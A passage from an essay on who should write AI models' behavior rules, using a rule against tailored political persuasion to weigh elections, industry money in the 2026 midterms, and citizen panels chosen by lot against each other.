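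No legislature has voted on the persuasion rule and no candidate has offered to change it, so voters have had no representatives' votes to follow and no reason to study the rule. Their present ignorance is therefore weaker evidence for the ignorance and capture argument than it looks. If Congress took up the rule, parties and newspapers would explain it. Guerrero would expect most voters to ignore the explanations, and judging by other technical subjects, he would probably be right.

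Users have one advantage over people affected by water policy because they encounter the rules directly. The campaign volunteer knows that the model refused to help with her letter, but John, the neighbor, sees only the letter that arrives.

### How much AI weighs in their votes

AI mattered in the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly because of data centers. In an NBC poll in October, 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. These results are compatible because a voter can have only one top issue but several major ones. Voters also sided against data centers in 39 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Reason's *It was a data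 center election after all* (2026). Yet Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, perhaps because candidates in both parties had turned against data centers by then.

These voters were thinking more about data centers than about AI models. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, its organizers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, which is the closest of these answers to a concern about behavior rules, though still not very close. Within AI policy, data centers may be the kind of hot-button issue that Guerrero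 blames for drawing attention away from other issues.

The previous section's best reply to Guerrero was that voters can steer policy by party label even when they know little else. For AI, the label doesn't help much yet. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party had an advantage in handling it. So most voters strongly want AI kept under control in general but can't tell which party would act on that. This could change quickly if the parties divide over AI, as they have over many other subjects, but voters still couldn't infer a party's position on tailored political messages from its position on data centers.

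### The industry's money in the 2026 midterms

Guerrero next argues that powerful interests capture officials whom nobody is watching. AI companies and their investors did try to influence who got elected. Most of their money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future at least $54 million. For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk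 more than $445 million.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of Federal Election Commission records for The Intercept, gives the fullest account from official filings. The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, put $50.7 million into the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went into the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, and he lost. The networks became cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how much the public disliked it.

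These figures understate the industry's political spending, because they leave out lobbying and some of the money is hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

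The spending totals make capture look more certain than it is. The better-funded side lost the Bores race. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a heavily Republican state. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, but many of them held safe seats. Money given to a candidate who is certain to win doesn't decide the race, though it may get the donor a hearing. A hearing is useful in Washington because blocking a law is much easier than passing one, and the network's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

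Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than industry money. This is plausible for data centers, where voters are paying attention. Guerrero's argument implies the opposite where voters aren't paying attention, and behavior rules get very little public attention. The two networks might restrain each other, since their donors disagree about regulation, mainly about whether a national system should override state laws. But Brockman and Amodei both help run companies that write their own behavior rules, and they might agree that the companies should keep doing so. If Congress ever took up the rules, the strongest pressure could well come from both networks at once.

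### How someone could steer a lottery panel

Selecting members by lot blocks several of these routes. Samuel Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024) describes three. First, nobody can influence who gets chosen. Second, members have no political or regulatory career to protect, so the prospect of a good job or a party's favor has much less hold on them. Third, they don't share the habits and blind spots of people who work in politics. Bribes and threats remain possible, but Bagg thinks officials can detect those more easily than a friendship that later leads to a directorship. Leading the Future's method of helping candidates early and hoping they remember would not work, because there would be no candidates.

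Bagg, a political theorist at the University of South Carolina, thinks a legislature chosen by lot would be dangerously easy to manipulate, because its members would depend on whoever set the agenda and taught them the subject. Professional regulators who rely on an industry for information often end up favoring it, even without corruption, and he sees no reason why amateurs would resist better. He argues from the nature of the task and offers no study of real panels being manipulated. The worry is unusually concrete for AI because the companies own the systems the panel would judge.

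Whoever words a panel's question can influence its answer. "Should AI models manipulate voters?" and "Should a company stop you from asking for help with a letter to your neighbor?" both describe the persuasion rule, but the first invites support for it and the second invites opposition. A company that commissioned the panel could also ask only about options it finds acceptable. Kris Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests that the public define values and priorities while experts handle technical implementation. This division works for many subjects but works badly for the persuasion rule, because nearly everyone can accept "no manipulation" and the dispute is about which letters count. If the panel chose the value and the drafters chose the examples, the drafters would decide what the rule forbids.

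Members would also need experts to brief them. Guerrero proposes drawing those experts at random, which protects members from capture only if the pool is large. Few people understand how developers train and test the leading AI models, and many of them have worked for one of a few companies. A panel could also hear from campaign lawyers, psychologists who study persuasion, and people who have received such messages. These outsiders could help members understand the rule's effects, but they would still have to rely on the companies for information about what the models can do.

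The companies' control over access is probably the hardest of these to get around. To judge the persuasion rule properly, a panel would want to know how often users ask for tailored political messages, how often the model refuses harmless requests for them, and how persuasive the model is when the rule doesn't apply. The company controls both the records and the version of the model without the rule. If it released only some of the records, the members might never learn what was missing.

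Public bodies can supply part of the evidence themselves. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A panel could use this evidence without asking any company's permission, and it makes OpenAI's stated caution look more reasonable than it might have a few years ago. But those comparisons are between AI and people, while the persuasion rule allows a general speech for Candidate X and forbids a letter aimed at John. The case for the rule depends on how much worse the letter is than the speech, so a panel would need evidence on that too.

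The same finding is a reason for caution about the software a panel uses. Organizers increasingly rely on it to gather and summarize what participants say, and Rose lists Pol.is, Talk to the City and Remesh among the available tools. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, proposes using the leading companies' models to run a first worldwide consultation quickly. Landemore acknowledges the risk, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, in some cases more secular or more individualist than those of any society on Earth. They also tended to reflect less moral diversity than exists in the world.

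The values a model expresses when asked about them may not affect how it summarizes meeting notes, so the comparison doesn't prove that a summary would be slanted, but it does give organizers a reason to check. A slant would be hard to notice in a summary of forty conversations, where a model might record "members valued personal autonomy" and omit the three who talked about family or religious duty. Landemore suggests putting several models in dialogue so that their disagreements leave a record, but adds that a small number of labs would still control them all. Members of a hundred-person panel could more simply write and vote on their own report. If the panel instead let ChatGPT moderate its debate on OpenAI's persuasion rule, it would be relying on that same rule to keep the debate fair.

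### Panels as juries

Bagg still supports choosing ordinary people by lot, but he wants them to check decisions instead of making laws. His "citizen oversight jury," modeled on the trial jury, would meet for a few days or weeks, with compulsory attendance to reduce the distortion that comes from relying on volunteers. It would decide whether the officials who made a particular decision had favored a private interest over a public interest already defined by law. Advocates for each side would present the evidence openly, so the jurors would not depend on a supposedly neutral facilitator. If the jurors found evidence of capture, they could overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for review.

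The standard of proof would vary. A jury on defense contracts might need proof beyond reasonable doubt that a company had manipulated officials, while a jury on a large merger might need only proof of some harm to the public. Bagg thinks people can often recognize a violation of the public interest without agreeing on what the public interest is. His main worry is that one more body with a veto would obstruct reform and protect the status quo.

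Suppose OpenAI loosened the persuasion rule four months before an election, after talks with one party's campaign. A jury could hear a civil liberties group argue that the change served that party and the company argue that it corrected excessive refusals, then decide within a week. Jurors could do this without knowing how to train a model, but they would need the company's internal messages about the change, which only a legal power to demand documents could guarantee.

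The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Bagg's jurors apply a standard that lawmakers have already written, and no statute defines the persuasion rule's purpose. A jury would have to use either a new law or the company's own published purposes. If it used the company's purposes, it could find that OpenAI had broken its word but could not object to a bad rule that OpenAI followed faithfully. If it used a new law, legislators would again control the standard. Bagg acknowledges that the legislature might design such juries in a biased way and replies that every oversight mechanism has this problem. That reply is weaker here than in most areas, because legislators have their own interest in how campaigns may use AI.

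Behavior rules also don't fit neatly on either side of Bagg's line between legislating and oversight. Writing the whole Model Spec is legislation in his sense, since it involves ranking privacy, honesty, helpfulness and safety across many situations. Deciding whether to keep a single rule, after seeing its wording and examples and hearing advocates for each side, is much closer to a jury's work. The people deciding would still have to judge what is best, which is harder than judging whether somebody cheated. Bagg would probably say that question is beyond a jury, but his reasons are strongest against general lawmaking and weaken somewhat as the question narrows.

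### What a single-issue body cannot trade

A drawback of narrowing the question is that a body dealing only with behavior rules cannot weigh them against a government's other aims. In the October poll that the Los Angeles Times described, Americans were about as likely to call protecting workers highly important as keeping AI under human control. Most said the same of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. A parliament can address these aims together in one budget or bill. A panel on behavior rules might forbid models to give certain medical advice without having any say over how many doctors the country trains.

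Guerrero lists this among the problems with his own single-issue legislatures, along with policies that fail to fit together, budgeting, and the impossibility of dividing subjects cleanly. He thinks better institutional design can plausibly deal with them. Leaving the budget to his Structural Assemblies would help when two bodies want the same money. It would help less with behavior rules, which cost the government almost nothing but burden users, companies and candidates. Bagg objects that separate bodies require someone to decide in advance how much each subject matters, and that facilitators would do this out of public view.

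The persuasion rule is closely related to campaign finance, voter privacy and free speech. A ban would take a cheap tool from the town council candidate who can't afford a consultant. A parliament could compensate her in the same bill with free mailings or public funding, and could stop parties from buying the personal data that makes tailoring possible. A panel could only keep or drop the ban, or perhaps write an exception for small campaigns that large ones would try to use. Panel members also couldn't trade votes. In a parliament, a small party that cared intensely about the ban could support an unrelated bill in exchange for votes on it, which gives weight to how strongly people feel as well as how many agree.

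Vote trading also helps industries. A senator could agree to weaken an AI rule in exchange for a factory or a clause in a spending bill, and few voters would connect the two. Guerrero sees an advantage in single-issue bodies because opponents can't stall a measure by starting a fight over something else. Such a body may suit behavior rules even though it can't act on neighboring subjects, so long as some general body can. It is a poor choice for any rule whose main effects fall outside the model.

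### Who gains from the persuasion rule

If an elected body wrote the persuasion rule, it would be regulating its own members. Capture usually requires an outside interest to influence officials, but here the officials have the interest themselves. They would want different rules, partly because some parties hold better data on voters than others. A well-known incumbent might also prefer a ban, because it would deny an unknown challenger a cheap way to reach people. Members could defend a permissive rule as free speech or a ban as protection from manipulation, and voters would have trouble telling whether they were acting on principle or for advantage. The opposition would have a strong reason to expose a rule that hurt its own candidates, but that safeguard would fail if incumbents in both parties wanted the same rule.

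OpenAI's own rule looks more neutral, since it applies to every campaign and probably costs the company little business. But the people who run AI companies now take part in elections. Brockman gave $25 million to a network that helped defeat Bores, while his company's rules determined whether candidates such as Bores could use ChatGPT to write to individual voters. There is no sign that the donation affected the rule, but an outsider would find it hard to know, and voters have no say over the donation or the rule. OpenAI's employees had some say, as many of them objected after the Bores race and Brockman withdrew from a second planned donation of $25 million.

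Panel members would mostly be in John's position, much more likely to receive a tailored political letter than to send one, though some would also want help writing to a neighbor or a school board. Their interests therefore match the public's better than a senator's or an AI executive's do. But whoever prepares the panel's choices would probably benefit most. If a company offered its current rule alongside two extreme alternatives, the panel would probably choose the current rule and give it a public endorsement. Letting opposing advocates propose options to the members would make that harder.

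The advantage of a panel also depends on the rule. Legislators gain nothing from a bad rule on nerve agents, so there is much less reason to take that decision away from them and more reason to worry about whether a panel of amateurs would understand the chemistry.

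## Landemore's case for representation by lot

Unlike Guerrero's case for lotteries, which depends largely on voters being inattentive and industries influencing politicians, Hélène Landemore's applies even when elections work well, because she thinks they are still only partly democratic. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that elections reserve power for a certain kind of person, and that a lottery with regular rotation would open it to everyone. She also argues that a varied group of ordinary people can reason better than a group of able people who think alike.

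### Elections favor people who stand out

Voters need some reason to prefer one candidate to another, so successful candidates have to stand out, whether through wealth, connections, confidence, a famous name or talent. Landemore takes this point from Bernard Manin, a theorist of representative government. A sensible, shy nurse unknown outside her hospital can run for parliament but has almost no chance of winning. Public funding would pay for her leaflets, but voters would still look for someone who stands out. Landemore therefore thinks the exclusion of people like her is built into elections and that no reform can fully remove it.

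Large democracies still need representatives, since millions of people can't debate a bill together. Landemore separates representation from elections. She defines a representative as someone who stands in for a group, and she considers representation democratic to the extent that everyone has equal access to that role. A lottery gives everyone in the pool the same chance of being chosen, and rotation periodically replaces members so that others can serve.

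Representation by lot is an old idea. In the symposium on Landemore's book (opened by Mansbridge's *Introduction*), the political theorist Daniela Cammack points out that Athens used a lottery among volunteers to choose the council that prepared its assembly's business. Athenian writers described the councillors as acting "on behalf of" the city, although nobody had voted for them.

Modern members don't always see themselves as representatives. In France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, 150 people chosen by lot proposed climate laws, and 35 percent of them said they spoke only in their own name. Landemore counts about 60 percent as having taken on some kind of representative role. But Ethan Leib, a law professor writing in the same symposium, notes that only 22 of the 150 claimed to speak for the public, while 25 spoke for people like themselves and 24 for a cause. He would have members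 swear an oath, as jurors do. On the persuasion rule, a member tired of campaign letters brings useful experience, but she would still need to think about the town council candidate who wants to send some.

### The principles of an open democracy

Landemore wants more than to put randomly chosen people in politicians' seats. She lists five principles for what she calls an open democracy:

1. Citizens have rights to participate beyond voting, such as proposing laws and forcing a referendum.
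2. Laws come out of deliberation, an exchange of reasons among free and equal people.
3. When people still disagree, the majority decides.
4. Representatives reach their positions by routes that are equally open to everyone.
5. The public can see what decision-makers do.

Landemore's main institution is an assembly of 150 to about 1,000 people, chosen by lot, that would sit for a few days to a few years. It would set the agenda and make laws, the rest of the public would contribute online, and the most important questions would go to a referendum. Elections would be optional. In her reply to the symposium, she accepts that a country could keep an elected executive under a legislature chosen by lot, and she expects real reforms to mix the two systems. She thinks a pure version of her system is plausible only where elections have not taken root, and suggests online communities built around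 cryptocurrencies as a possible example. AI companies are similar in that no elected body currently writes their rules.

Peter Stone, a political theorist at Trinity College Dublin, objects that the people as a whole would do very little in such a system. The electorate at least acts together in an election, whereas a lottery selects people one at a time. Landemore replies that participation rights would leave room for mass movements and popular votes. She also says the whole system would need approval by referendum at certain points to be legitimate.

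### Democratic, legitimate and good representatives

According to *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?* (Revel, 2023), Landemore calls representatives democratic if the process that selected them was inclusive and equal, legitimate if people have properly authorized them to act, and good if they serve the interests of the people they represent. A representative can have one of these qualities without the others. Elected politicians are legitimate because voters authorized them, but only partly democratic because so few people could realistically have won. *Landemore* (2021), a post on Equality by Lot, summarizes her view that bodies chosen by lot are properly authorized if a majority approves the use of the lottery in a referendum open to all voters.

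These distinctions help in judging a panel that a company has convened, though the post's author dismisses them as formalities that distract from what governments do. Suppose OpenAI drew 500 users in a fair lottery and promised to adopt whatever version of the persuasion rule they wrote. By Landemore's definitions, the members would be democratic representatives of the users, and perhaps good ones, but they would not be legitimate, because no majority had agreed that they should decide. The campaign volunteer whose letter the model refused could be told that she'd had a fair chance of a seat, but not that the public had given the panel its job.

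Landemore allows that silence can count as something like approval, an idea she calls tacit majoritarianism. If anyone may attend a meeting, it is reasonable to assume that those who stay away are content to let the others decide. Cammack thinks this works only when participation depends entirely on a person's own choice. A lottery doesn't meet that condition, because people who were never invited couldn't have come.

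Revel offers a more generous account, in which people authorize a lottery body as a whole because it is fairly composed and includes a wide range of people. This account would help a company. But if a fair draw were enough, OpenAI and a consumer group could each convene a panel on the persuasion rule and get opposite answers, and both panels would have the same right to decide. A vote beforehand could settle which panel has the authority to decide.

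A parliament could also create the panel by law, passing on some of the authority it got from voters. The philosopher Joshua Cohen notes in the symposium that all of Landemore's modern examples, including the French convention, worked with the authorization of elected institutions, so they can't show how a panel would do without it. If a parliament created the panel for the persuasion rule, politicians could word its task and abolish it if they disliked its answer.

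A referendum would avoid much of that, but it isn't clear how long its authority would last. People who approved a panel on AI rules might not have foreseen what the models would be doing five years later, and some of the people living under its decisions would have been too young to vote. Landemore is unsure how often such votes should happen and would mostly leave it to citizens to call them. She also warns that adding lottery bodies without taking power from elected ones could put the two in conflict and paralyze the system.

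### How equal the chance is

Landemore concedes that the democratic advantage of lotteries over elections becomes "quite thin" if most people can't plausibly expect to serve someday. One of her examples is the German-speaking region of Belgium, which fills 29 seats every year and a half from a population of 76,000. Landemore's book gives a 67 percent chance of being chosen over a lifetime, but Revel calculates that the chance is below 2.3 percent and that the region would have to replace its members about every ten days to reach Landemore's figure. The most generous estimate, which also counts the region's temporary panels, is 18 percent. In a country of ten million that chose a new parliament of 10,000 every year, the lifetime chance would still be under 10 percent.

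Revel's better defense of the lottery is what she calls passive inclusion. Few people will ever sit in the assembly, but people with most kinds of experience will probably serve at some point, while under majority elections some kinds might never be represented. The equal chance of selection therefore has a more modest value, which is that nobody will be shut out because of who they are, even though most people will never get a turn in power.

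Refusals weaken the case further. Christopher Achen, a political scientist at Princeton, reports in the symposium that 80 percent of the people drawn for an Icelandic assembly declined, as did well over 90 percent of those drawn in Canada and the Netherlands. Well-educated people held more than twice their proportional share of the seats in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. Landemore replies that quotas, payment and childcare make panels much more representative, and that elected parliaments overrepresent wealthy, educated men by far more. She is right about parliaments, but quotas make a panel more representative by giving people unequal chances of being chosen.

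Landemore's two arguments conflict over how to select members. The argument from equal access favors a plain lottery, even if the resulting group is unbalanced. The argument that diverse groups reason better favors quotas. Compulsory service would satisfy both, but a company can't compel its users to attend the way a government can compel its citizens.

### The theorem behind the diversity argument

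Landemore thinks nobody can know in advance what knowledge a political problem will require, so the safest course is to include as many ways of thinking as possible. Her best-known support for this is a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who summed it up as "diversity trumps ability". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticizes the result but gives an example that makes it clear. In the version below, which uses invented names and turns his values into points, three people look for the best of four answers. The table shows where each ends up when working alone.

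| Starting answer | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25 points) | B | A | B |
| B (50 points) | B | C | B |
| C (75 points) | D | C | C |
| D (100 points) | D | D | D |

If every starting answer is equally likely, Ana is the most able of the three, averaging 75 points to the others' 69 or so. Adding more people who think exactly like Ana doesn't help, because they all get stuck at B. Ben and Cy do better than such a group, averaging 81 together, because Cy moves them from A to B and Ben moves them from B to C. A group of all three always reaches D.

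Hong and Page proved a general version. If the pool of problem solvers is large enough, the best performers in it will all be copies of the single best type, and a big enough group drawn at random will beat them. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Everyone scores the answers on the same scale, and one answer is best.
- Nobody ever makes an answer worse.
- Whenever the group is short of the best answer, someone in the population can improve on it.
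- There are unlimited copies of each type of person.

Romaniega argues that the result follows almost entirely from these assumptions. If someone can always improve the answer and nobody can spoil it, a group that includes every type of person is certain to reach the best answer unanimously. He also objects to the copies, which make the "able" group one person repeated many times. With assumptions he considers more realistic, he proves that ability beats diversity. He concludes that the mathematics, properly applied, would support a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

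The mathematician Abigail Thompson had already criticized Hong and Page's arguments in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calling them fundamentally flawed and an example of the misuse of mathematics in social science. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends their theorem, arguing that her criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity. The paper accepts, though, that her discussion of random selection matters for people who use the theorem to defend democracy.

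Hong and Page's theorem can be valid and still tell us little about parliaments. The example of Ben and Cy is useful because it shows that people with different methods can help one another when they get stuck. But the theorem compares a varied group with a group of identical people, and nobody is proposing a committee of identical experts. The realistic alternative to a lottery panel is a group of able people from different fields, and the theorem doesn't show that the panel would do better. This is a serious problem for Landemore's wider claim that democracy tends to make better decisions than any alternative. According to *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), that claim rests heavily on Hong and Page's work.

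Evidence about real groups is mixed. Achen says that decades of research on groups, including juries, have found serious irrationality, such as groupthink, the pressure to agree with the rest of the group. He complains that advocates of citizens' assemblies hardly discuss it. Landemore cites a randomized trial in which deliberation improved participants' knowledge of the evidence, and a comparison that found an Irish citizens' assembly deliberated better about abortion than a parliamentary committee did. These findings are encouraging about how panels learn and argue, but they don't show that panels reach better answers than specialists would.

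### Values and predictions in the persuasion rule

Hong and Page's theorem doesn't support the idea that lottery panels should do best on value judgments, because it requires everyone to agree on what counts as a better answer. Cohen raises this objection to Landemore, arguing that the theorem appears to assume away the disagreement she wants deliberation to handle. The persuasion rule involves value judgments, technical predictions, and a third task that suits a panel better than either.

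Finding out how much more persuasive a tailored letter is than a general speech takes experiments. A hundred people with different backgrounds might suggest a good experiment, but their discussion can't replace it. Discussion is also not enough to settle a rule on nerve agents, because a random draw is unlikely to include anyone who can tell whether a particular answer about chemistry is dangerous. The assumption that someone can always improve on the group's answer therefore fails. A toxicologist, a police officer and an emergency doctor would be a diverse group in the relevant sense, and choosing them wouldn't require a lottery.

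Landemore's argument is strongest on the question of which letters the rule's wording would cover. People who disagree about political persuasion can still agree that a rule has misfired if it stops a disability charity from writing to a legislator about the legislator's voting record. A retired canvasser, a school board candidate and someone who has received a cruel letter would each notice cases that the others missed. Because they share the aim of finding the rule's mistakes, they are quite similar to Ana, Ben and Cy.

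The comparison isn't perfect, because fixing one mistake can create another. For example, an exception for small campaigns would create a new mistake if large campaigns found a way to use it. So the members would need to test each change, and some tests would require the company's help. This task also doesn't need a lottery, since an open call for comments would find hard cases too.

The remaining question is how to weigh a citizen's freedom to persuade her neighbor against the neighbor's interest in being left alone. People who agree on every fact can disagree about that, and the Hong–Page result does not help resolve the disagreement. A varied panel is still valuable because it includes people with something to lose on each side and makes them harder to ignore. But the members who lose the vote, and the people who agree with them, still need a reason to accept the result. That reason has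 to come from the fairness of the draw and from whoever authorized the panel.

### When the affected public is the whole world

Both of those sources are weaker for a model that people use worldwide. Suppose a global panel on behavior rules had 1,000 members and replaced them all every year. With roughly six billion adults, each would have a one in six million chance of being chosen in a given year and about a one in 100,000 chance over sixty years. To give everyone a 50% chance of serving at least once in sixty years, the panel would need about 69 million members a year.

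A lifetime is also the wrong period to measure. Rotation is meant to give people who are governed now a turn at governing later, which makes sense for a parliament that will still be passing budgets in thirty years. But OpenAI revises the Model Spec every few months, so a user who dislikes the current rule gains very little from a possible seat decades from now.

Passive inclusion holds up better, but not completely. On a purely random worldwide panel of 1,000, a country with six million adults would have one member on average and a 37 percent chance of having none. Organizers could reserve seats for small countries, but then someone in a small country would have a better chance of being selected than someone in India.

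Before companies had published detailed behavior rules, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, a global assembly to agree on the limits of AI and a universal bill of rights, with local assemblies writing specific policies. Landemore was then advising an OpenAI program on democratic input to AI, and her 2026 plans for AI are also worldwide. Dividing the work between global and local assemblies suits the persuasion rule, because campaign customs and election laws differ between countries. French and Indian panels might reasonably set different limits, and a model could follow whichever rule applied where the message would be read.

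The 2023 article suggests that the United Nations commission the process, as the most likely source of legitimacy at the global level. That falls well short of the standard in *Open Democracy*, because the UN represents governments, many of them not freely elected. UN approval would be better than one company's, but it isn't approval by a majority of the people affected. No one has ever held a worldwide referendum, and organizers would first have to decide who could vote.

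Landemore tentatively suggests in the book that democratic principles should also apply inside firms. For an AI company, this could mean giving employees a say, but John, the neighbor, works somewhere else. A lottery among users might leave him out too. The pool that best fits his case is the electorate whose vote the letter is meant to influence. That electorate already has a list of its members and a way to hold a referendum. But the company whose rule is at stake may be based in another country and not be obliged to follow the result.

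## What elections provide: authorization and accountability

John's electorate already chooses its lawmakers by voting, which gives its adults four separate things. They authorize someone to decide before that person decides anything, they can withdraw that authority at the next election, they each have one vote, and they choose between rival programs whose supporters have good reason to attack the competing ones. A system can have some of these without the others. For instance, Americans gave Donald Trump a second term in 2024, but the Constitution bars him from a third, so voters can now punish only his party.

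### Granting authority in advance

Annabelle Lever's defense of elections starts from the idea that citizens should be able to see themselves as making the law as well as having to obey it. Lever values elections because they give people who don't want a political career a part in politics. Voters decide together who sits in the legislature, and under proportional representation nearly all of them get a representative they support. Anyone who wants a larger part can run for office when she chooses, or when other people ask her to. The town council candidate could campaign on letting small campaigns use AI, but under a lottery she would have to wait for an invitation and would probably never get one.

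The usual substitute for electoral authorization is the founding referendum that Landemore proposes, in which voters approve the use of a lottery. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, describe what voters would be agreeing to as deference. They quote the philosopher John Burnheim, who would have citizens accept the decisions of a group that is well informed, well motivated and statistically similar to them. Citizens could criticize the group or protest, but they would have no formal role in judging what it had done.

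Elections, like panels, depend on some deference. People who voted for the losing side accept the winners only because they accept the procedure, and few living voters approved their country's electoral system. The larger difference is that elections renew authority every few years. A panel system could copy this by expiring unless voters approved it again, though voters might hardly have noticed a panel on AI behavior rules before being asked to judge it.

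Panel members may not want the public to vote on their proposals. Lever cites a study of France's climate convention, whose members disagreed over whether to press for a referendum. Opponents commonly argued that the public would vote in a less enlightened way than the members now could. Anyone who wants a referendum should therefore write it into the rules before the panel meets.

### Removing people and reversing decisions

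Repeat elections let voters replace a bad representative, and they give every representative who wants to stay a reason to avoid angering voters. Landa and Pevnick think this limits how bad government can get, even when voters pay little attention. Members chosen by lot know they will leave whatever they do. The available substitutes each help with part of the problem:

- **Short terms** limit the damage any member can do, but inexperienced members depend more on permanent staff, who can also stall until the members leave. Longer terms reduce that dependence and make each member more valuable to an industry that wants influence. Landa and Pevnick think no length of term avoids both problems.
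- **Audits and penalties** have a long history, and many early lottery systems punished officeholders severely. But people who volunteer despite the risk of punishment may be bolder, fonder of attention or more interested in politics than people who decline, and demographic quotas can't correct for that. Compulsory service would, at a cost to freedom that Landa and Pevnick compare to *The Hunger Games*.
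- **Recall** would let voters dismiss a member, if they could work out whom to blame. Lever doubts that outsiders could fairly separate one member's responsibility from the group's.
- **A duty to give reasons** would let the public see how a panel reached its conclusion. Here there is some evidence from France. Pénigaud de Mourgues, in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, draws on his observation of two national conventions, and reports that members often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds, forgot their reasons quickly or risked inventing them afterward. He thinks a very different design could encourage members to explain themselves better.

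These problems are most serious for a legislature that sits for years. A hundred people who meet for four weekends to discuss the persuasion rule hold no seats they could lose and cannot vote themselves pensions. The public instead needs a way to reverse their rule, which is easier to provide. A parliament could repeal it, a later panel could reconsider it, or voters could call a referendum. The company can also change the text at its next revision, so the public would also need a way to stop it from dropping the panel's rule.

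### An equal say

In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati argue that supporters of government by lot confuse an equal chance of power with political equality. Having the same one in a million chance of ruling each other does not by itself make two people equals. In a passage that Pénigaud de Mourgues quotes, they say a lottery equalizes the chance to "exercise unilateral power over others". In an election, by contrast, millions of people exercise power together, and each counts once.

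Suppose a panel of 100 votes 60 to 40 to drop the persuasion rule. Those sixty people have changed what campaigns can easily send to everyone in the country. John had an equal chance of being selected for the panel, but that doesn't make him part of the decision. No feature of the panel can fix this. An open call for comments would let him speak, but only a vote by the whole electorate, before or after the panel met, would give him an equal say.

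An equal vote does not bring equal influence. But wealthy groups could also shape opinion and reward helpful members if an assembly were chosen by lottery, and Landa and Pevnick conclude that nobody has shown which system would be more equal overall. The equal vote is therefore still an advantage of elections, though a smaller one where money has more influence.

### A contest between programs

Landemore objected that elections favor people who stand out. Lafont and Urbinati reply that she is looking at the wrong thing, since voters often know almost nothing about a candidate except her party and its promises, and choose her for those. By choosing one program over another, voters limit what their representatives can do until the next election. This reply doesn't resolve the problem of unequal access to office, because a shy nurse is still unlikely to become a candidate, but it does show that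 people who never run can still shape the direction of policy.

In the same book, Lafont and Urbinati make the broader charge that supporters of lotteries contradict themselves when they claim both that a panel mirrors the public and that its members judge better than the public because they have studied the question. They see in these claims a mixture of populism (a few people embody the people) and technocracy (politics is a matter of finding the right answer). Pénigaud de Mourgues finds this unfair, because elected parliaments also claim both to represent the range of opinion and to refine it, and because supporters of lotteries reject rule by experts. He has a point about the labels "populism" and "technocracy", but Lafont and Urbinati's worry still applies to a panel whose members think their resemblance to the public excuses them from explaining themselves to it.

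Organizers can imitate a contest by having opposing advocates argue before the members. Lever also suggests experimenting with how panels report, since knowing why members disagreed can be as useful as knowing what they agreed on. But the French conventions suggest that members will avoid conflict if they can. According to Pénigaud de Mourgues, they formed strong emotional bonds, tried to include every point of view, and rejected procedures that might divide them, including majority voting. They also kept away from party politics, and he thinks many observers would find the result depoliticized. A panel like that might agree that AI models should not manipulate voters, but never vote on whether the campaign volunteer may have her letter. Pénigaud de Mourgues adds that nobody knows whether this harmony would last if the decisions were binding.

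### How blunt a vote is

Landa and Pevnick favor elections but call the vote "too coarse a tool" to keep representatives in line. A representative may decide hundreds of questions in a term, and each voter has one vote to judge them all. An invented example shows how far policy can then differ from voters' opinions. Five voters choose between parties X and Y, which disagree on three issues. The table shows which party each voter agrees with on each issue, and every voter supports the party she agrees with on more issues.

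| Voter | Taxes | Immigration | Persuasion rule | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
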